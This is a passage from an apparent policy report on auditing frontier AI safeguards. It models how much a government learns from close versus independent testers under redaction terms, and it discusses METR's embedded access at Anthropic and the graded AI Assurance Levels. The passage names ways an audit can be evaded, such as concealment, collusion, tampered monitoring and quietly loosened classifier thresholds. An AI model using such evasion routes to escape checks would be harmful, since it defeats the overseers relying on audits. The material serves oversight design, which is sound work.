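Letting companies withdraw without disclosure is harder to defend, because readers can't allow for withdrawals they don't know about. Four companies finished the exercise, and the report would have looked the same if a fifth had withdrawn after a bad result. METR may have had to offer that option to get anyone to join a pilot, but a later round could at least publish the list of companies that start.

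### A worked example

Suppose a tester finds a share *f* of a safeguard's flaws and may report a share *r* of those to the government. The tester tells the company everything it finds, so the company learns about a share *f* of the flaws and the government learns about *f* × *r*.

| Tester | Finds (*f*) | May report (*r*) | Company learns | Government learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close but gagged | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
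| Distant but free | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Close, with narrow redactions | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

In this example, the distant tester finds 30% of the flaws and the close tester finds 80%, but the government learns more from the distant tester if the close one is barred from sharing its findings. The company would always choose the close tester and has no reason of its own to care about *r*, the share of the close tester's findings that reaches the government. For the government, the close tester becomes the better source once *r* exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375.

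Using both the tester whose contract restricts disclosure and the one free to report doesn't make up for the restriction. If they find flaws independently of each other, the government learns of 1 − (1 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.30), or about 47%, of the flaws, still well short of 72%.

The example treats all flaws as equal. Suppose there are 100 flaws, ten of them severe, and the tester working closely with the company finds 80, including eight of the severe ones. Under narrow redactions, it can report 72 and must withhold eight. If the company redacts the most sensitive material, the eight withheld flaws could be the severe ones.

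It also treats *f* and *r* as separate, but a company that expects its tester to talk to the government may give the tester less access. If *f* fell below a third, even the tester with narrow redactions would tell the government less than the distant one. And *r* may not be a single number. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. So *r* was close to 1 for the conclusions but below a half for that evidence. Those terms governed publication, and the terms for telling a government could be looser or stricter.

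Coverage also matters, because a distant tester can examine every product on the market while a close tester can examine only those whose makers invite it. If four companies have equally many flaws, a close tester with narrow redactions who is invited by two of them gives the government 36% of all the flaws, compared with 30% from a distant tester who covers all four. If only one company invites the close tester, the figure drops to 18%.

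The table does not cover timing, false alarms or what happens after a flaw is reported. A flaw reported a week before launch is more useful to a government than one reported a year later. The distant tester's findings reach the public, which may push a reluctant company to make repairs when a private report would not. Close collaboration also carries a risk of leaks, since a close tester holds material that would help an attacker.

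### Arrangements that aim for both

Companies could have different people improve safeguards and judge them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors keep a strict boundary between assurance and consulting. For safeguards, one team would work with the engineers for months, and another, which had given no advice, would decide whether the result was good enough. OpenAI had enough testers to try this with GPT-5.6, but it has described UK AISI and the four private red teams only as finding flaws for it to fix. Its November agreements come closer to this separation, since Goodfire mostly helps OpenAI's researchers while METR and Apollo Research assess OpenAI's work. However, these agreements concern alignment more than misuse.

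Using a fresh team for the final test would address both self-judgment and tuning. The new team could receive the design documents, to save it a week of learning the system, but not the earlier team's attacks. FAR.AI did part of this by accident for its July ranking, when it attacked the released GPT-5.6 Sol after others had spent weeks on earlier versions. A planned final test would have to happen before launch, which would be hard for testers given only four business days.

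Rotation is a milder version, in which some of the testers change with each model and the rest carry the knowledge forward. A company could drop a tester for being critical and call it rotation, so the schedule would have to be fixed in advance or set by someone outside the company. Rotation also needs enough testers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at the end of 2025. No developer has announced a rotation rule for its safeguard testers.

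The October terms for METR's work at Anthropic let METR's embedded team publicly question redactions, CNA reported. The looser rules for the November assessment let Anthropic redact any nonpublic information, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

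Some public and pooled funding for outside testers already exists. METR receives money from the AI Security Institute and pooled philanthropic funds, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible sources, including an industry levy, a regulator-run fund, and payment by insurers, who would lose money if an auditor understated a risk. It recommends none of them yet because there is little evidence about how well they work. Funding from these sources would still leave testers dependent on companies for access.

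METR handles that dependence partly by also evaluating models without company involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 as partnerships and those of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as having no company involvement. The independent evaluations maintain the skills METR would need if a company stopped inviting it.

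Governments can also choose testers themselves, as the European Commission did with the FAR.AI consortium. That removes the worry that companies will pick lenient testers, but it doesn't solve the problem of getting access before launch.

#### The bank examiner

Anthropic compares METR's place in the company to that of the permanent inspectors regulators put in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the daily work well, because both kinds of examiner sit inside the institution, read its internal records, talk to its staff and can watch decisions being made instead of reading about them afterwards.

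The comparison with bank examiners doesn't fit the balance of power well. A regulator decides who examines a bank, and the bank can't send the examiner home, whereas Anthropic chose METR and defined what METR may see. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change but generally keep their findings confidential, while METR can publish but can't order anything. A bank's regulator learns everything its examiners find, and the public learns very little. Under METR's arrangement the public learns a good deal more, but no government has a special claim on the findings.

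Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised another objection in Global Security Mag. He argued that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, while Anthropic has six people who must read as many documents as an employee would and also design their own evaluations. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, though he preferred the arrangement to nothing. He is right that six people cannot cover everything, but they can settle a narrow question, such as whether the public product runs the same classifiers that outside testers attacked, if they have time to investigate it.

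### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by AVERI's Miles Brundage, handles the trade-off by grading how much confidence an audit deserves. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices, based on deep and secure access to nonpublic information. Unlike the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) also cover time, methods and the auditor's independence. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

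| Level | Length | Access | What could still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with classifiers on or off; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
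| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Collusion; tampered monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January, it said AAL-1 was achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. It said the higher levels might be feasible during 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. The cost estimates are loose, but they imply that CAISI's entire annual budget of $10 million would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits.

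Under this scheme, auditors with more access must also be more independent. An AAL-1 auditor mainly has to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 requires cooling-off periods for staff and limits how much an auditor can depend on one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 calls for several independently selected teams. This reverses the usual bargain, in which a tester accepts more restrictions in return for more access. It makes sense because an auditor who relies on private evidence is asking the public for more trust.

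For safeguards, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, the auditor does limited red-teaming of one system and takes most of the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 adds extensive red-teaming and access to every mitigation, and auditors check statistically that the model they tested is the one customers use. That check would catch a swapped model, but a company can loosen a classifier's threshold without changing the model. The auditor would therefore have to keep testing the product.

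The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's embedded work at Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into any level. METR takes no payment, which meets a condition of AAL-3, and it can see internal systems over a long period. But it has no access to the model's architecture, Anthropic chose METR as the auditor, and no oversight body receives the unredacted findings.
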